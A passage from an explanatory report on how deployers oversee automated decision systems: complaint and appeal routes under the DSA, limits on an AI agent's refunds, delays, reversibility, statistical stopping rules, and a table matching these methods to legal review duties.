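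Complaining also has to be easy. The Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's mechanism for challenging moderation decisions breaches the DSA, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Platforms can limit the volume of complaints by suspending people who repeatedly file baseless ones, as the DSA allows. YouTube did so 1.5 million times in the second half of 2025. Few users take their disputes to independent bodies. Maynard counted 14,989 such disputes in that half-year, about one for every 3,000 complaints the platforms decided. The platforms lost 85.5% of the disputes that reached a decision, though these were probably among the strongest cases.

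Review on request satisfies laws that give people a right to contest a decision, but not laws that require human review before the decision takes effect.

### Limits, delays and a way to stop

Because some errors do harm before anyone can complain, a deployer can limit how much damage the system can do without a person's approval. Suppose a shop lets an AI agent issue up to 20 refunds a day, of at most €50 each. The shop can't lose more than €1,000 a day to bad refunds from the agent, even if every one is wrong and nobody reads any of them. However, these limits don't catch errors, and staff need time to handle the larger refunds that the agent passes to them.

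A delay gives people or software a chance to intervene. Meta holds new adverts for 24 hours while automated tools check them. The bank could similarly queue its refusals overnight, but this would only delay them unless someone checked the totals before the refusals went out. A supervisor who looked in the morning might see, for example, that refusals had tripled.

Making actions reversible limits the harm from mistakes that are caught soon enough. An agent can archive files instead of deleting them, and a platform can hide a post before removing it for good. But restoring a post may not repair the harm. If a platform takes down an announcement of a Saturday demonstration and restores it on Monday, it is too late for the post to draw anyone to the event. Payments, emails and drug injections are even harder to reverse, so these are the actions a deployer most needs a person to approve individually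 beforehand.

A stopping rule sets in advance when to switch the system off. Suppose the firm samples 300 outputs a day, normally finds errors in 1% of them, and stops the system if it finds eight or more. At the normal error rate, it would stop the system needlessly about once every 87 days. If an update raised the error rate to 5%, the firm would have a 98% chance of stopping the system on the first day. By then the system could have released all 10,000 of that day's outputs, including about 500 wrong ones, unless the firm held them back until reviewers had read the sample. Reading the daily sample would also occupy five of the firm's 20 reviewers.

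Choosing the number in advance matters because a manager with a backlog will be tempted to explain away the eighth error. Meta uses a looser version. Before launching a new moderation tool, Meta records what the tool would have done without letting it act, and human reviewers check the results. After launch, Meta tracks the numbers of actions, appeals and successful appeals. If these numbers look abnormal, engineers may send a sample to human reviewers, or withdraw the tool if it is clearly broken.

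The table compares these methods with three kinds of legal duty. The first is a duty to review each output, which might cover insurance denials. The second is a duty to oversee the system, as in Article 14. The third is a duty to review on request, as in the DSA and Colorado's law.

| Method | Review each output before it takes effect | Oversee the system | Review on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection by risk | Only for the outputs selected | Yes, if the deployer also samples the rest | No |
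| Random sampling | Only for the outputs sampled | Partly, by measuring errors | No |
| At least one human reading, with AI allocating more | Yes, if the law requires only one reviewer | Yes | No |
| AI checking AI | No | Partly, as an extra check | No, and Colorado bars AI assistance |
| Human review after a complaint | No | Partly, by revealing some errors | Yes |
| Caps, delays and stopping rules | No, unless a person reviews during the delay | Yes, if someone has the power and information to stop the system | No, but they can keep a decision reversible until the review |
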